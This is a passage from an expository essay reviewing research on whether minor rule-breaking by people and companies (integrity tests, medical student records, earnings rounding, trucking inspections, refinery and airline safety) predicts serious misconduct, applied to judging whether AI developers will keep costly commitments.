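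Nearly twenty years later, Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, repeated the exercise with stricter rules about which studies to include, which left them with 104. They estimated a validity of 0.15 for job performance and 0.32 overall for counterproductive work behaviour (theft, unjustified absence, breaking rules and so on). The estimate for counterproductive behaviour depended heavily on who reported it, and the estimate for job performance depended heavily on who had done the study.

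| What the test predicted | Correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Counterproductive behaviour, by the employee's own account | 0.42 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, in the employer's records | 0.15 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, as reported by other people | 0.11 |
| Job performance, in studies by test publishers | 0.27 |
| Job performance, in studies by others | 0.12 |

The test publishers and Ones's team both published critiques of the analysis by Van Iddekinge's team, challenging its choice of studies and some of its decisions and values. Van Iddekinge's team replied in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012). They had rechecked the studies they could obtain from the 1993 analysis, and only about 30% met their criteria. Some of the types of study they had excluded gave implausibly high figures, up to 0.80 for studies that compared the questionnaire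 with a polygraph. They also argued that the disputed decisions made little or no difference to their results.

Sackett and Neal Schmitt tried to reconcile the two analyses that same year. In his slides, which seem to predate the dispute, Sackett had put the average correlation at 0.2 to 0.3, between the two camps' estimates. Statistical corrections probably explain only a little of the disagreement about job performance, and the choice of studies seems to matter much more. When Van Iddekinge and colleagues made an illustrative correction for the narrow range of people whom employers hire, their estimate rose only from 0.15 to 0.18.

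The gap between 0.42 and 0.15 is the most important one in the table for predicting misconduct, and it has two plausible explanations. First, employers don't catch every thief, so their records make any test look worse than it is. *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1992), the full report behind their 1993 paper, anticipated this explanation. Second, someone who is frank on the questionnaire will also tend to be frank about what he has stolen, which makes the test look better than it is when thefts are self-reported. The true figure is probably somewhere in between. Comparing a developer's promises with its own account of how it kept them is likely to produce the same sort of inflation.

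### Medical students who skip the paperwork

Medical schools provide a closer parallel because they record what students did, not only what they said. Stern, Frohna and Gruppen (2005) looked at whether students carried out very minor duties, including filling in required course evaluations and immunisation paperwork. These forms are easy to complete and easy to check, so they resemble publishing a system card on time about as closely as anything in the research on individuals.

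*Disciplinary Action by Medical Boards and Prior Behavior in Medical School* (Papadakis, Teherani and colleagues, 2005) summarises the finding that students who were not thorough in their first two years, and who could not see their own weaknesses, were more likely to be identified as unprofessional when they began working with patients. Hardly anyone skips an immunisation form for personal gain, so the connection is more likely to be carelessness than dishonesty, as with the brown M&M's.

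Papadakis and colleagues followed people for much longer. They identified 235 graduates of three American medical schools whom state medical boards had disciplined between 1990 and 2003. The most common reason was drug and alcohol use. Others included negligence, fraud and sexual misconduct, though a few were as minor as neglecting continuing education. The researchers compared these doctors with 469 graduates of the same schools, from roughly the same years, who had not been disciplined. Investigators then read all the doctors' old student files, without knowing who had been disciplined, and rated any complaints about unprofessional behaviour.

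| | Disciplined later | Not disciplined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Unprofessional behaviour in the student file** | 92 (39%) | 90 (19%) |
| **None, or only a trace** | 143 (61%) | 379 (81%) |

Of the 235 disciplined doctors, 92 had a record of bad behaviour in medical school, compared with 90 of the 469 others, an odds ratio of about 2.7. After adjustment for sex, specialty, admission test scores and failed courses, the odds ratio was 3.0 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 4.8). Bad behaviour in medical school predicted discipline better than poor grades or low test scores did.

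Only about 0.6% of doctors with bad student files would be disciplined, compared with half in the top row. The share in the top row is so high because the researchers chose one disciplined doctor for every two others, whereas the national rate they give is 0.3%. At that rate, 30 of every 10,000 doctors would be disciplined, and about 12 of those 30 would have had bad files as students. About 1,900 of the 9,970 who were not disciplined would also have had bad files.

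The 0.3% is probably an annual figure, so the risk over a whole career must be higher. But even if it were 5%, about 90% of the students with bad files would never face discipline. An odds ratio of 3 compares two groups and doesn't measure how common the outcome is in either.

In the same data, a bad file was about twice as common among doctors who were later disciplined as among those who were not (39% against 19%), and a clean file was about three-quarters as common (61% against 81%). These likelihood ratios are some of the best real evidence for the weak form of the claim over the strong one, because a clean file was only slightly reassuring and most of the disciplined doctors had one.

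The low base rate is specific to doctors, however. If you put the chance that a developer would break its promise to halt at 50%, and the same ratios applied, a bad record on small norms would raise that to 67% and a good one would lower it to 43%. Both assumptions are hypothetical, but the example shows that mediocre evidence can be useful when the outcome is very uncertain.

Repeated lapses also seem to be a worse sign than occasional ones. The investigators counted how often each student's file mentioned irresponsibility, such as unreliable attendance at clinic or failing to follow up on patients' care. One or two mentions made no difference to the risk of discipline after adjustment (odds ratio 1.0), but three or more gave an odds ratio of 8.5. Only 24 people were in this last group, 20 of them disciplined doctors, so the confidence interval is wide (1.8 to 40). Still, the pattern is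 what you would expect if everyone lapses occasionally but only some people do so habitually.

### From the laboratory to the tram

Personnel records and student files don't directly show whether someone who takes a small opportunity to cheat also takes others. Economists have tested this by giving people a chance to cheat in an experiment and comparing the result with what the same people do in ordinary life.

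For *Cheating in the Lab Predicts Fraud in the Field*, Dai, Galeotti and Villeval (2016) recruited 244 passengers without a monthly pass as they got off trams and buses in Lyon, and another 35 people at the transport company's office for paying fines. Each participant privately rolled a die and reported which of three equally likely colours had come up. Blue paid nothing, yellow €3 and red €5. Only 11% reported blue, though about 33% must have rolled it. If nobody lied to their own disadvantage, about two-thirds of the people who rolled blue reported another colour.

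At the end, an assistant offered to exchange each passenger's used ticket for a free day pass. Of the 244 people from the trams and buses, 102 had no valid ticket to show. The share of people who lied about their die roll to get the maximum payment was higher among these fare dodgers than among ticket holders. However, researchers can only use the die rolls to work out how many people in a group lied, not which ones.

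The researchers also had participants play a game in which they decided whether to buy a ticket for an imaginary bus. Unlike the die, the game recorded each person's choices. The results were again in line with real fare-dodging, except among passengers who had no ticket but said they never travelled without one. These people, who presumably cared about how they looked to others, cheated less in the game than their behaviour elsewhere would suggest.

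This exception is a problem for anyone who relies on small observable norms, because a record of only checkable acts will make people who care about their image look more honest than they are.

Dai and colleagues review several similar studies. Nurses in India who reported suspiciously high dice rolls were more often absent from work. Schoolchildren who cheated at coin tossing misbehaved more at school, and prisoners' dishonesty in the same kind of task was associated with offences committed in prison. John List's study of market traders found little connection between cheating in an abstract laboratory game and cheating at the market, but only 17 of the traders were dishonest, so the study isn't strong evidence either way.

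On the whole, this research supports a modest general tendency, and it is better evidence than the questionnaires because people had real money to gain. But in Lyon the tram ticket cost only €1.70 and the die paid at most €5. The researchers deliberately matched the stakes to make the comparison fair, so they tested whether small dishonesty predicts other small dishonesty.

### What larger stakes do

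Education Week (2023) describes a well-known experiment that tested whether people become less honest as the reward for dishonesty grows. Assistants handed in more than 17,000 "lost" wallets at places such as banks and hotels. Each wallet was a clear plastic case with a business card inside, and the amount of cash varied from none upward. The researchers then waited to see whether the staff would contact the owner.

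Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues reported the opposite in 2019. Staff tried to return 40% of the wallets with no money and 51% of those with about $13. In the three countries where the researchers also used wallets with about $94, staff tried to return 72% of them. This is probably because keeping a fuller wallet feels more like stealing, and most people don't want to think of themselves as thieves.

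This is encouraging but limited evidence, because $94 would change few people's lives. Each employee saw only one wallet, so the experiment shows how honest people are on average at each amount, not whether the people who return $13 would also return $94. To find that out, researchers would have to observe the same people facing both small and very large temptations, which is expensive and ethically difficult. The study of disciplined doctors comes closest, since a doctor can lose his licence, but the researchers had no measure of how much each doctor had been tempted.

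The chance of being caught may affect lying more than the size of the reward does. Kajackaite and Gneezy used a game in which participants silently guess the outcome of a roll, see it, and then say whether they guessed right, so nobody else can know whether they are lying. People lied more in this game as the reward grew, but a larger reward made little difference in a version where they might still fear exposure. Breaking a promise to halt work on a model that no outsider has seen offers a very large reward and a low risk of exposure, while breaking one of the usual small norms offers neither.

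### From people to companies

Traits belong to individual people, and the careless student is the same person as the doctor who is disciplined twenty years later. But the people who built up a company's record may have left by the time a costly commitment comes due. Even if nobody leaves, a correlation between one person's behavior in small and large matters gives no reason to expect a correlation between the behavior of different departments.

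The feelings that restrain individuals may also weaken inside an organisation. The employee who keeps a wallet has to live with having taken it, but when a company breaks a promise, no one person may feel responsible, especially if lawyers have approved the wording and managers can point to a competitor that is about to do the same. In a 1969 experiment described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 70% of people who were alone tried to help when they heard a woman scream in the next room, compared with 7% of those sitting with a stranger who didn't react.

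Averaging also works differently for companies. If one engineer set one option that controls how a crawler fetches millions of pages, all those fetches reflect a single decision, so the k in the Spearman-Brown formula is closer to 1 than to a million.

The usefulness of a correlation also depends on what the prediction is for. Sackett notes that employers justify integrity tests by their effect on a whole workforce. A firm that hires thousands of cashiers can benefit from a correlation of 0.15, because its mistakes about individuals average out and no single cashier can do much damage. But governments deal with only a handful of leading AI developers, can't reject most of them in favour of better applicants, and could suffer very badly from misjudging one.

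Finally, most of the people in these studies didn't know that anyone would use their small acts to judge them, so, unlike developers, they had little reason to keep a clean record for show. Hartshorne and May worked hard to keep their pupils from suspecting anything, and the passengers in Lyon thought they were answering a survey about transport.

The character of the people who run a company can still affect how it behaves, and researchers have linked executives' private misconduct to misconduct at their firms. But establishing that link requires data on firms, because findings about schoolchildren, cashiers or doctors don't guarantee it.

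## Do companies that bend small rules commit larger misconduct?

Evidence from company accounts is more relevant to AI developers than evidence from schoolchildren or tram passengers, because organisations produce the accounts. Listed companies publish results every three months, and regulators, courts and the companies themselves later identify some of the results that were wrong. The best-known study of this kind examines a breach of about a tenth of a cent.

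### The missing 4s

American companies report earnings per share, which is profit divided by the number of shares, to the nearest cent. A company with 100 million shares that made $12.4 million in a quarter earned 12.4 cents a share and reports 12. With another $100,000 of profit, it would have earned 12.5 cents and reported 13. An extra cent normally takes $1 million of profit. The accountants may be able to add the $100,000 just by slightly raising their estimate of how many customers will pay their bills.

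An outsider can't tell whether a company did this in a particular quarter, but can look for signs of it across thousands of quarters. If nobody adjusts the figures, each digit from 0 to 9 should appear in the tenths-of-a-cent place about 10% of the time. If companies push 12.4 cents up to 12.5, there will be too few 4s. Grundfest and Malenko (2009) named this pattern in *Quadrophobia* and built a measure of it from each company's history.

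Validea's *Look For The Number 4 in Quarterly Earnings* summarises the figures from the published version. Among more than 15,000 companies, a 4 appeared 8.7% of the time, so about one in eight of the expected 4s was missing. The rate was 8.2% for companies that analysts followed, and 7.2% when rounding up would let a company meet or beat analysts' forecasts.

Carelessness doesn't explain this well, because random mistakes would push results in both directions. The *Online Appendix for “Quadrophobia”* shows that the pattern reverses for companies making a loss, which gain from rounding down (a loss of 12.4 cents becomes 12). Their 4s are slightly more common than expected, at 10.3%. The appendix also links missing 4s to short-term accounting items such as unpaid bills, but not to unusual production costs or research spending. That makes sense, because a company has little time to change how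 it operates between calculating its earnings and announcing them.

A case against the pest-control company Rollins shows how a company can round up its earnings. According to Shearman & Sterling's *SEC Announces Settled Enforcement Action Alleging Management Of Earnings Figures*, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, alleged that the finance chief ordered a $1 million cut to a reserve in July 2017. Earnings then came to 24.62 cents a share, which Rollins reported as 25 cents. The SEC also found weak internal controls and undocumented entries in other quarters, but it didn't accuse anyone of intending to deceive.

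Much of the rounding up may break no rule, because accountants have legitimate discretion over estimates. It resembles an AI developer choosing the most flattering of several defensible ways to run a benchmark.

### From a tenth of a cent to an enforcement action

In *Quadrophobia* (2022), Malenko, Grundfest and Yao Shen tested whether companies with missing 4s were more likely to go on to commit an accounting violation that led to SEC enforcement, a restatement (a correction of published accounts) or a class action for securities fraud. They counted a company as missing 4s if it had reported none in its last few profitable quarters.

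The percentages below show how often a violation began within the next five years. They are approximate because they are converted from the regression coefficients in the appendix.

| How the violation came to light | At least one 4 in the last four profitable quarters | No 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SEC enforcement | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Restatement | 15.6% | 16.4% |
| Class action | 2.5% | 2.8% |

All three differences are in the same direction, and with 608,408 company-quarters in the enforcement analysis, they are unlikely to be due to chance. But they are tiny. The first two are equivalent to correlations of about 0.01, compared with about 0.2 between any two of Hartshorne and May's honesty tests. Such correlations are lower when outcomes are rare, but the practical difference is also small. An investigator who picked companies by this flag would find only 16 future enforcement cases per thousand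 instead of 13.

One reason is that the flag is crude. A company that never adjusts its earnings has a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of going four quarters without a 4, so most flagged companies have probably adjusted nothing. Over 40 quarters the chance falls to 1.5%, and a lasting habit does show up in records this long. In an analysis that left out the last quarter of each financial year, companies with no 4 in 40 earlier quarters reported one in the next quarter 7.0% of the time, compared with 8.7% for the rest.

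However, a longer record doesn't help much in predicting serious trouble. Using ten quarters instead of four cuts false alarms among honest companies from 66% to 35%, but the gap in later enforcement stays about the same, at roughly 1.4% against 1.6%. Noise therefore can't be the whole reason the prediction is weak. Companies seem fairly consistent in how they round, but rounding is only weakly related to fraud.

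The ten-quarter flag still predicted SEC enforcement after the researchers controlled for 28 other warning signs, mostly from existing fraud-detection models. For restatements, the flag stopped being statistically significant when they added the last sign, inventory turnover, but adding it also reduced the number of observations from about 36,000 to 31,000.

People often cite the computer maker Dell, which reported no 4 between its stock market listing in 1988 and 2006, according to AlixPartners' *Four is the loneliest number*. In 2007 Dell restated about four years of results, and in 2010 it settled SEC charges that it had used hidden reserves to manipulate its quarterly figures. An honest company would have about a 1 in 1,600 chance of reporting no 4 in 70 quarters, so Dell's run was probably not luck. But the analysis of Dell's digits came out after the restatement, and nobody has published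 a matching list of companies with long runs and honest accounts. Grundfest told The Stanford Daily that it is "very hard" to use the measure on one company, and that it works better for describing a pool of companies.

Financial pressure fits the evidence better than the other explanations. Missing 4s are more common when the chief executive's pay depends more on the share price, when the company expects to breach the terms of its debts, and when analysts start to follow it. Validea reports that Malenko sees them as a sign of an aggressive reporting culture. The two explanations are compatible, since many companies face forecasts and only some respond by adjusting reserves. But if pressure is the main cause, a developer's record from a comfortable period may not help much in predicting how it will behave when a rival is ahead.

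### Executives with criminal records and expensive boats

If culture explains the link, the link should be traceable to the people at the top. Davidson, Dey and Smith (2014), in *Executives' 'Off-the-Job' Behavior, Corporate Culture, and Financial Reporting Risk*, ran background checks on chief executives and finance chiefs. They recorded earlier legal infractions, from traffic violations and drink-driving to domestic violence, and separately recorded who owned expensive cars, boats or houses. They then tested whether these records were associated with fraud, as documented in SEC enforcement actions, or with unintentional errors in the accounts.

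The SEC was more likely to name executives for fraud if they had legal records. But a chief executive's record had no relation to fraud by other insiders, honest errors or other signs of weak controls. Chief executives who owned luxury goods were no more likely to commit fraud themselves, but their companies had more fraud by other insiders and more errors, and the difference grew the longer they stayed. Part of the growth in fraud was associated with the arrival of a similarly free-spending finance chief, weaker monitoring by the board and more pay in shares.

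This counts somewhat against the idea that a leader's small breaches spread through a company. The leaders' rule-breaking didn't appear to spread to others, while a lax attitude to spending and supervision, which broke no rules, did. But background checks are expensive, so the samples were small, and fraudulent companies made up a much larger share of them than of companies in general. As with the disciplined doctors, researchers can't use such a sample to estimate how many executives with a speeding ticket will commit fraud.

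*Executives' Legal Records and the Deterrent Effect of Corporate Governance* (2019) studies insider trading by comparing executives at the same company. This helps a great deal, because colleagues share the same culture, controls and financial pressure. Executives with legal records made more profit from trading their own company's shares than colleagues without them, and the more serious the offence, the larger the profit. High profits don't prove that a trade was illegal, but measuring them doesn't depend on the SEC catching anyone.

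Many companies have blackout periods, when insiders may not trade. These reduced the trading profits of executives who had only traffic offences, but seemed to make no difference to the profits of those with serious records, who were also more likely to trade during a blackout. So executives with minor offences responded to an enforced rule. A small breach by itself may mostly identify people who take liberties when they can, and whose later conduct depends on whether they are monitored.

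### Advisers who offend again

Financial advisers provide the largest sample. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) uses the records of every adviser in the United States from 2005 to 2015, about 1.2 million people according to Investment Executive. Seven percent had a record of misconduct, and about a third of those had more than one offence.

Financial advisers with a record of misconduct were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. According to the paper's introduction, reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Financial Adviser Misconduct*, this holds even when they are compared with advisers at the same firm at the same time, so a bad market or a greedy employer can't explain the difference.

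The fivefold difference is far larger than any effect in the digit study, but repeat misconduct is easier to predict. The median settlement with a customer was $40,000, so the first offence was usually not small. The study shows that advisers who have harmed customers tend to harm more of them, which is stability rather than consistency. For AI developers, the equivalent would be using one broken costly commitment to predict another. That would probably work much better than using late documents, but it is only possible after a developer has broken a costly commitment.

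The differences between firms are more relevant. At some of the largest, more than 15% of advisers had misconduct records, while others employed very few such advisers. Firms that hired advisers with records also had more past misconduct, and advisers were more than twice as likely to offend where executives had records. Egan and colleagues call this "matching on misconduct". It can preserve a company's character through staff turnover, because the people who leave are replaced by others like them.

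Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms specialise in misconduct and sell to unsophisticated customers, while others use a clean reputation to attract sophisticated ones. The second group's clean record is good evidence of future conduct only while it keeps attracting those customers.

### Late accounts

Filing an annual report late breaks an easily checked rule, so it is the closest financial equivalent of publishing a system card late. Late filing is a plausible warning that something is wrong with the accounts, but *Accounting Restatements* offers an explanation that involves no dishonesty. Good accounting has large fixed costs, so a small or unprofitable company trying to maximise its value will hire fewer or less competent accountants, who will take longer and make more mistakes that the company later has to correct.

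On this account, late reports and restatements occur together because both result from having too few staff. Most restatements seem to be honest mistakes. Hennes, Leone and Miller (2008) classified about 74% of those in a US government database as unintentional. A late report may therefore predict error better than it predicts fraud.

Some lateness is harder to excuse as a lack of capacity. The executives with serious legal records were also more likely to report their share trades to the SEC after the deadline, and reporting one's own trade doesn't require a large accounting department. Over time, an overstretched company should be late with most things, including good news, while a company with something to hide should be late mainly when the contents are embarrassing. A useful check on an AI developer would be whether its late system cards are for the models with the most worrying test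 results.

### From unpaid wages to false accounts

The studies so far cover only finance. A developer's small norms cover copyright, publication and testing, so it matters whether a company that breaks one kind of law also breaks others. Aneesh Raghunandan examined this in 2021 by studying wage theft, the failure to pay employees what the law requires. Wage theft was more common when companies only just met their earnings targets. This suggests that financial pressure is a shared cause of wage theft and accounting manipulation, since both can help a company meet its target.

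He also found that the relationship changed once the authorities caught a company. Undetected wage theft came before financial misconduct, but companies caught underpaying staff became more likely to move on to misreporting. If the pressure remains, closing off one method makes the other more attractive. A developer that cleans up its record on a small norm after bad publicity has therefore not necessarily become more honest in general.

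This link was between two kinds of serious lawbreaking, both with money at stake, so it is weaker evidence about norms that have little to do with profit. Separate research covers physical safety violations, where the outcome is an accident rather than a deception.

### Who gets caught

All of these studies count detected misconduct, which may be quite different from the misconduct that happened. In a hypothetical example, 50 of 1,000 companies with an earlier violation falsify their accounts, and so do 50 of 1,000 companies without one. If regulators watch the first group more closely and catch 20 of its 50 falsifiers, but only 10 of the 50 in the second group, an earlier violation will seem to double the risk even though it makes no difference.

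*The road not taken* describes how the SEC, with limited resources, passes over many cases that shareholders pursue successfully in court. The SEC's priorities also change. According to Cornerstone Research's *SEC Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Activity*, it began only 10 accounting and auditing cases in 2025, down 68% in a year and one-fifth of the average for the previous eight years. Fraud presumably did not fall as sharply. A researcher using those cases as the outcome would therefore find far less fraud to predict, even if companies were committing as much as before.

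The dates in misconduct databases can also mislead. *Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research* found that four popular databases first recorded a case, on average, between 150 and 1,017 days after the misconduct became public. An apparent early warning that predates the database entry might therefore have come after the misconduct was already public.

The study of missing 4s is less exposed to this problem than the others. Its enforcement analysis uses quarters up to the end of 2011, and regulators seem to have started using the digit test seriously only later. Kim, Marcogliese and Solomon (2018), in *Potential SEC Inquiry*, describe press reports that SEC economists had replicated parts of the study and that the agency had sent questions to at least ten companies. The SEC brought the first cases from the resulting initiative in 2020 and was still using the initiative in 2023,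 when it charged the mirror maker Gentex (SEC, 2023). The link also appears in restatements and private lawsuits, which don't depend on the SEC alone. But repeating the study with current data might show a stronger link simply because the SEC now looks for missing 4s.

The same thing could easily happen with AI developers. Journalists and researchers who catch a company ignoring robots.txt will probably read its next system card more carefully and find more problems in it.

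### Thousands of companies, and someone to judge them

Detecting links this weak takes a lot of data. Researchers need about 80,000 independent observations to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.01, compared with about 200 for a correlation of 0.2. With only the sixteen companies that signed at Seoul, the correlation would have to be about 0.5 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, and nothing in the digit study suggests a link nearly that strong.

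Financial researchers could also rely on others to decide what counted as misconduct. The SEC can demand internal documents, and a company that restates its accounts publicly admits that they were wrong. If an AI developer mistakenly or dishonestly places its own model below the threshold, there may be no similar public correction.

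## Do minor safety violations predict disasters?

Safety researchers can count serious outcomes more reliably than financial researchers can, because people usually notice truck crashes and refinery fires, while accounting fraud can stay hidden for years. Inspectors have also collected millions of records of minor breaches to compare with those outcomes. These records help predict crashes in trucking, but in oil refining, a good record on minor injuries came just before one of the worst American industrial accidents in decades.

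### How the US scores trucking companies

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates American truck and bus companies, monitors more than 500,000 of them. Most crash too rarely for FMCSA to judge their safety from crash records alone, so it relies heavily on roadside inspections, in which officers check a vehicle and its driver for up to 899 possible violations.

FMCSA's *Safety Measurement System (SMS) Methodology* (2024) sorts these violations into six categories: unsafe driving, driving hours, vehicle maintenance, drugs and alcohol, hazardous materials, and driver fitness (licences, training and medical certificates). A seventh category covers past crashes. The calculation for vehicle maintenance is fairly typical:

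1. FMCSA gives each violation a severity weight from 1 to 10, based on its association with crashes and on expert judgement. It adds more if the inspector took the vehicle off the road.
2. It multiplies the severity weight by a time weight, which is 3 for the last six months, 2 for the six months before that, and 1 for the year before that. It ignores anything older than two years.
3. It adds up the results and divides them by the total time weight of the carrier's inspections, so that frequent inspections don't raise the score by themselves.
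4. It ranks the carrier from 0 to 100 against carriers with a similar number of inspections, with 100 the worst.

Suppose a carrier was inspected twice (in reality too few inspections for a score). Last month's inspection found violations with a total severity of 10, and the one 18 months ago found none. The carrier's score before ranking is (10 × 3) / (3 + 1), or 7.5. If the older inspection had found the violations instead, the score would be (10 × 1) / (3 + 1), or 2.5.

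FMCSA flags most carriers at the 65th percentile for unsafe driving, driving hours or crashes, and at the 80th for the other categories. A flag can lead to a warning letter or an investigation. FMCSA's *Approved Changes to SMS Methodology* describes a smoother way to compare carriers with different numbers of inspections, but J. J. Keller's guide *How are the Safety Measurement System (SMS) percentile ranks calculated?* (November 2025) still presents the seven-category version as current.

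### Flagged carriers crash more

FMCSA tested the system by calculating scores from 2009 and 2010 data and then counting crashes from January 2011 to June 2012. The National Academies' *Improving Motor Carrier Safety Measurement* (2017), a review ordered by Congress, gives the results.

| Categories in which FMCSA flagged the carrier | Crashes per 100 vehicles |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.69 |
| 1 | 4.26 |
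| 2 | 5.77 |
| 3 or 4 | 6.24 |
| 5 or more | 7.17 |

Carriers with at least one flag had 79% more crashes per vehicle than carriers with none, though the gap was 60% for fleets of more than 500 vehicles. The relationship between flags and crashes is far stronger than the one between missing 4s and accounting fraud.

A later snapshot, from March 2016, helps compare the weak and strong forms of the claim. Flagged carriers operated about 25% of all vehicles but had 46% of the next month's crashes. A vehicle that crashed was about 1.9 times as likely as vehicles in general to belong to a flagged carrier, and about 0.7 times as likely to belong to an unflagged one. These ratios are almost the same as those for the disciplined doctors and their student files. Again, a bad record was more informative than a good one, and unflagged carriers had more than half of the crashes.

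These tests probably overstate somewhat how well the scores predict crashes. One of the seven categories is past crashes, so part of the result is past crashes predicting future ones. A long-haul truck also covers more miles than a local delivery truck, which gives it more chances to be inspected and to crash. And inspectors choose which vehicles to stop, so they may find more violations at companies they already distrust.

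Driver fitness, which covers problems such as untrained drivers and invalid licences, didn't fit the pattern. Carriers flagged for it had 9% fewer crashes than the national average. But when FMCSA looked only at for-hire carriers that mostly use tractor-trailers, those flagged had 7.21 crashes per 100 vehicles, compared with an average of 5.20 for tractor-trailer fleets. That average seems to include companies that carry only their own goods, so the two figures may not be quite comparable. One explanation for the reversal is that the full sample includes many carriers that make short trips, which rarely end in serious crashes.

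Most types of violation also predict very little. The National Academies cite a government audit that found a clear association with later crashes for only 13 of 750 types. This is partly because 593 of the 750 occurred at fewer than 1% of carriers, which makes any association hard to detect.

The National Academies defend the use of a broad list of violations anyway. Their example is a truck that inspectors often cite for "minor lights out". The dead light may never cause a crash, but a company that doesn't replace its lights may be neglecting its brakes too. A violation can therefore help identify companies that don't take safety seriously, even if it doesn't cause crashes itself.

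The review concluded that the idea was right overall but several features needed improvement (National Academies, *New Report Finds FMCSA's Safety Measurement System to Be Conceptually Sound*, 2017). Critics had pointed to incomplete crash data, large differences between states in how often officers inspect and what they record, and severity weights that fitted crash data poorly. The reviewers recommended that FMCSA spend two years developing a model based on item response theory, a method from educational testing. The model would treat each violation like an exam question and estimate from the data how much that violation reveals about a carrier's general attention to safety. FMCSA later studied such a model and decided against using it.

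### Which drivers crash

Carriers employ many drivers, so it also helps to look at individuals. The American Transportation Research Institute, the trucking industry's research body, has studied individual drivers four times since 2005. The latest study, *Predicting Truck Crash Involvement* (Markus and Murray, 2022), used the 2017 and 2018 records of 583,805 drivers. It first compared crash rates for one kind of violation at a time, then put all the kinds of violation into a single statistical model.

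| On the driver's record | Increase in crash likelihood, considered alone | Odds ratio in the combined model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failing to yield right of way | 141% | 2.14 |
| A past crash | 113% | 1.48 |
| False or missing log book | 49% | 1.16 |
| Speeding | 47% | 1.26 |
| Breaking the rules on driving hours | 47% | 1.13 |
| Oversize or overweight load | 31% | 1.11 |

Failing to yield is the strongest predictor in the table and also the violation closest to being a crash itself. Reckless driving, which roughly doubled the likelihood of a crash, is also close to being one. The odds ratios in the combined model are lower mostly because the same drivers tend to commit several violations.

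These results are about ordinary crashes more than disasters. In about two-thirds of the crashes, the worst result was a towed vehicle, and 2% were fatal. Markus and Murray also selected drivers inspected in early 2019 and then looked back at their records, so their sample would miss a driver who quit or died after a crash in 2018.

Even so, trucking is the best case for using minor violations to predict something more serious. It has hundreds of thousands of carriers and drivers, its crashes are common enough to count, and outsiders do the inspections.

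### Heinrich's triangle

Many safety managers believe that minor accidents in general are a warning of major ones. The idea comes from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. After analysing about 50,000 incidents, he concluded that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 incidents without injury. People usually draw this as a triangle, with the major injury at the top.

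Nobody can check Heinrich's ratio. According to *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), researchers have no access to his data, and it isn't clear whether the data came from a single workplace or a whole industry.

Even a correct ratio wouldn't show that minor accidents predict major ones. If all 29 minor injuries in an industry were cuts and sprains, and the one major injury came from a gas explosion, the ratio would match Heinrich's, but a company that prevented every cut and sprain would be just as likely to have an explosion. The triangle describes how common accidents of different severity are. To use it for prediction, you also need to know that workplaces with more minor accidents go on to have more major ones.

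### Texas City

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit that made petrol components. They overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, partly because the instruments that should have warned them weren't working properly. The liquid overflowed into an old vent system that was open to the air and formed a cloud of vapour, which ignited. The explosion killed 15 people, most of them in or near temporary trailers, and injured about 180.

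BP had been pleased with the refinery's low injury rate, but the US Chemical Safety Board concluded in 2007 that the rate had given BP a misleading picture of the danger. An independent panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker reached a similar conclusion about all five of BP's American refineries. BP had taken improving injury figures as a sign that it was also controlling the risk of fires, explosions and toxic releases.

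Injury rates mostly count falls, strains and cuts. A company can reduce these with handrails, gloves and reminders to be careful, but those measures don't stop a tower from overflowing. Preventing an overflow requires repairing instruments, replacing old equipment and investigating anything odd that happens during a startup, and BP had been doing these badly for years. The Safety Board also found that refinery workers often signed off on safety steps that nobody had carried out.

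BP had plenty of relevant warnings. The same vent system had released flammable vapour several times in the previous decade without a disaster, and the liquid in the tower had risen too high during most of its startups in the previous five years. These events were also minor, at least in the sense that nobody died. If BP had tracked them instead of minor injuries, it would have had good reason to worry.

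Texas City is only one case, and people remember it because of the explosion, just as they remember David Lee Roth finding brown M&M's because the stage then collapsed. It shows that a refinery can have a good injury record and a high risk of explosion, but not whether refineries with good injury records are safer than others on average.

### Airlines and building sites

Researchers have to compare many companies to answer that kind of question. In the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang compared large American airlines' rates of non-fatal events between January 1990 and March 1996 with their passengers' chance of being killed on a randomly chosen flight.

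| Non-fatal events counted | Correlation with passengers' risk of death |
| --- | --- |
| Incidents only | -0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | -0.21 |
| Accidents only | -0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | -0.34 |

Airlines with more non-fatal events had slightly lower death rates, whereas all four correlations should be positive if minor events warn of fatal ones. Counting only serious accidents made the measure a worse predictor, though more serious events should be the better warning. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, reported incidents and accidents per flight doubled, while passengers' risk of death fell by two-thirds.

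The comparison does not show that near misses make an airline safer. It probably covered only about ten airlines, and with ten, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.63 in either direction to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Fatal crashes were also so rare that the airlines' death rates depended mostly on luck. Between 1987 and 1996, USAir's passengers faced about five times the risk of passengers on the other long-established national airlines. In the previous decade, their risk had been about one-fifth that of the other airlines' passengers. Barnett and Wang calculated that even if all these airlines had been equally safe, there was an 11% chance that the unluckiest would do as badly as USAir did.

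If the airlines really were about equally safe, no measure could have predicted which would crash. So this study is fairly weak evidence against Heinrich's triangle.

Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998) found that fatal and non-fatal accidents in Finnish construction were negatively correlated, which is often cited as evidence that the two have different causes. Part of the explanation may be reporting. A builder can leave a sprained wrist unreported, and his employer may prefer that he does, but a death is hard to hide. Where minor accidents go unreported, a low count of them can be a bad sign.

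Wright and van der Schaaf compared accidents and near misses on British railways and found that they had the same causes. This probably does not hold in every industry.

### Mines and falling roofs

The best evidence for some version of the triangle comes from mining. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, followed 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012 and tested whether a mine's accidents in one year predicted a death there in the next. In 668 cases, a mine had at least one death in a year.

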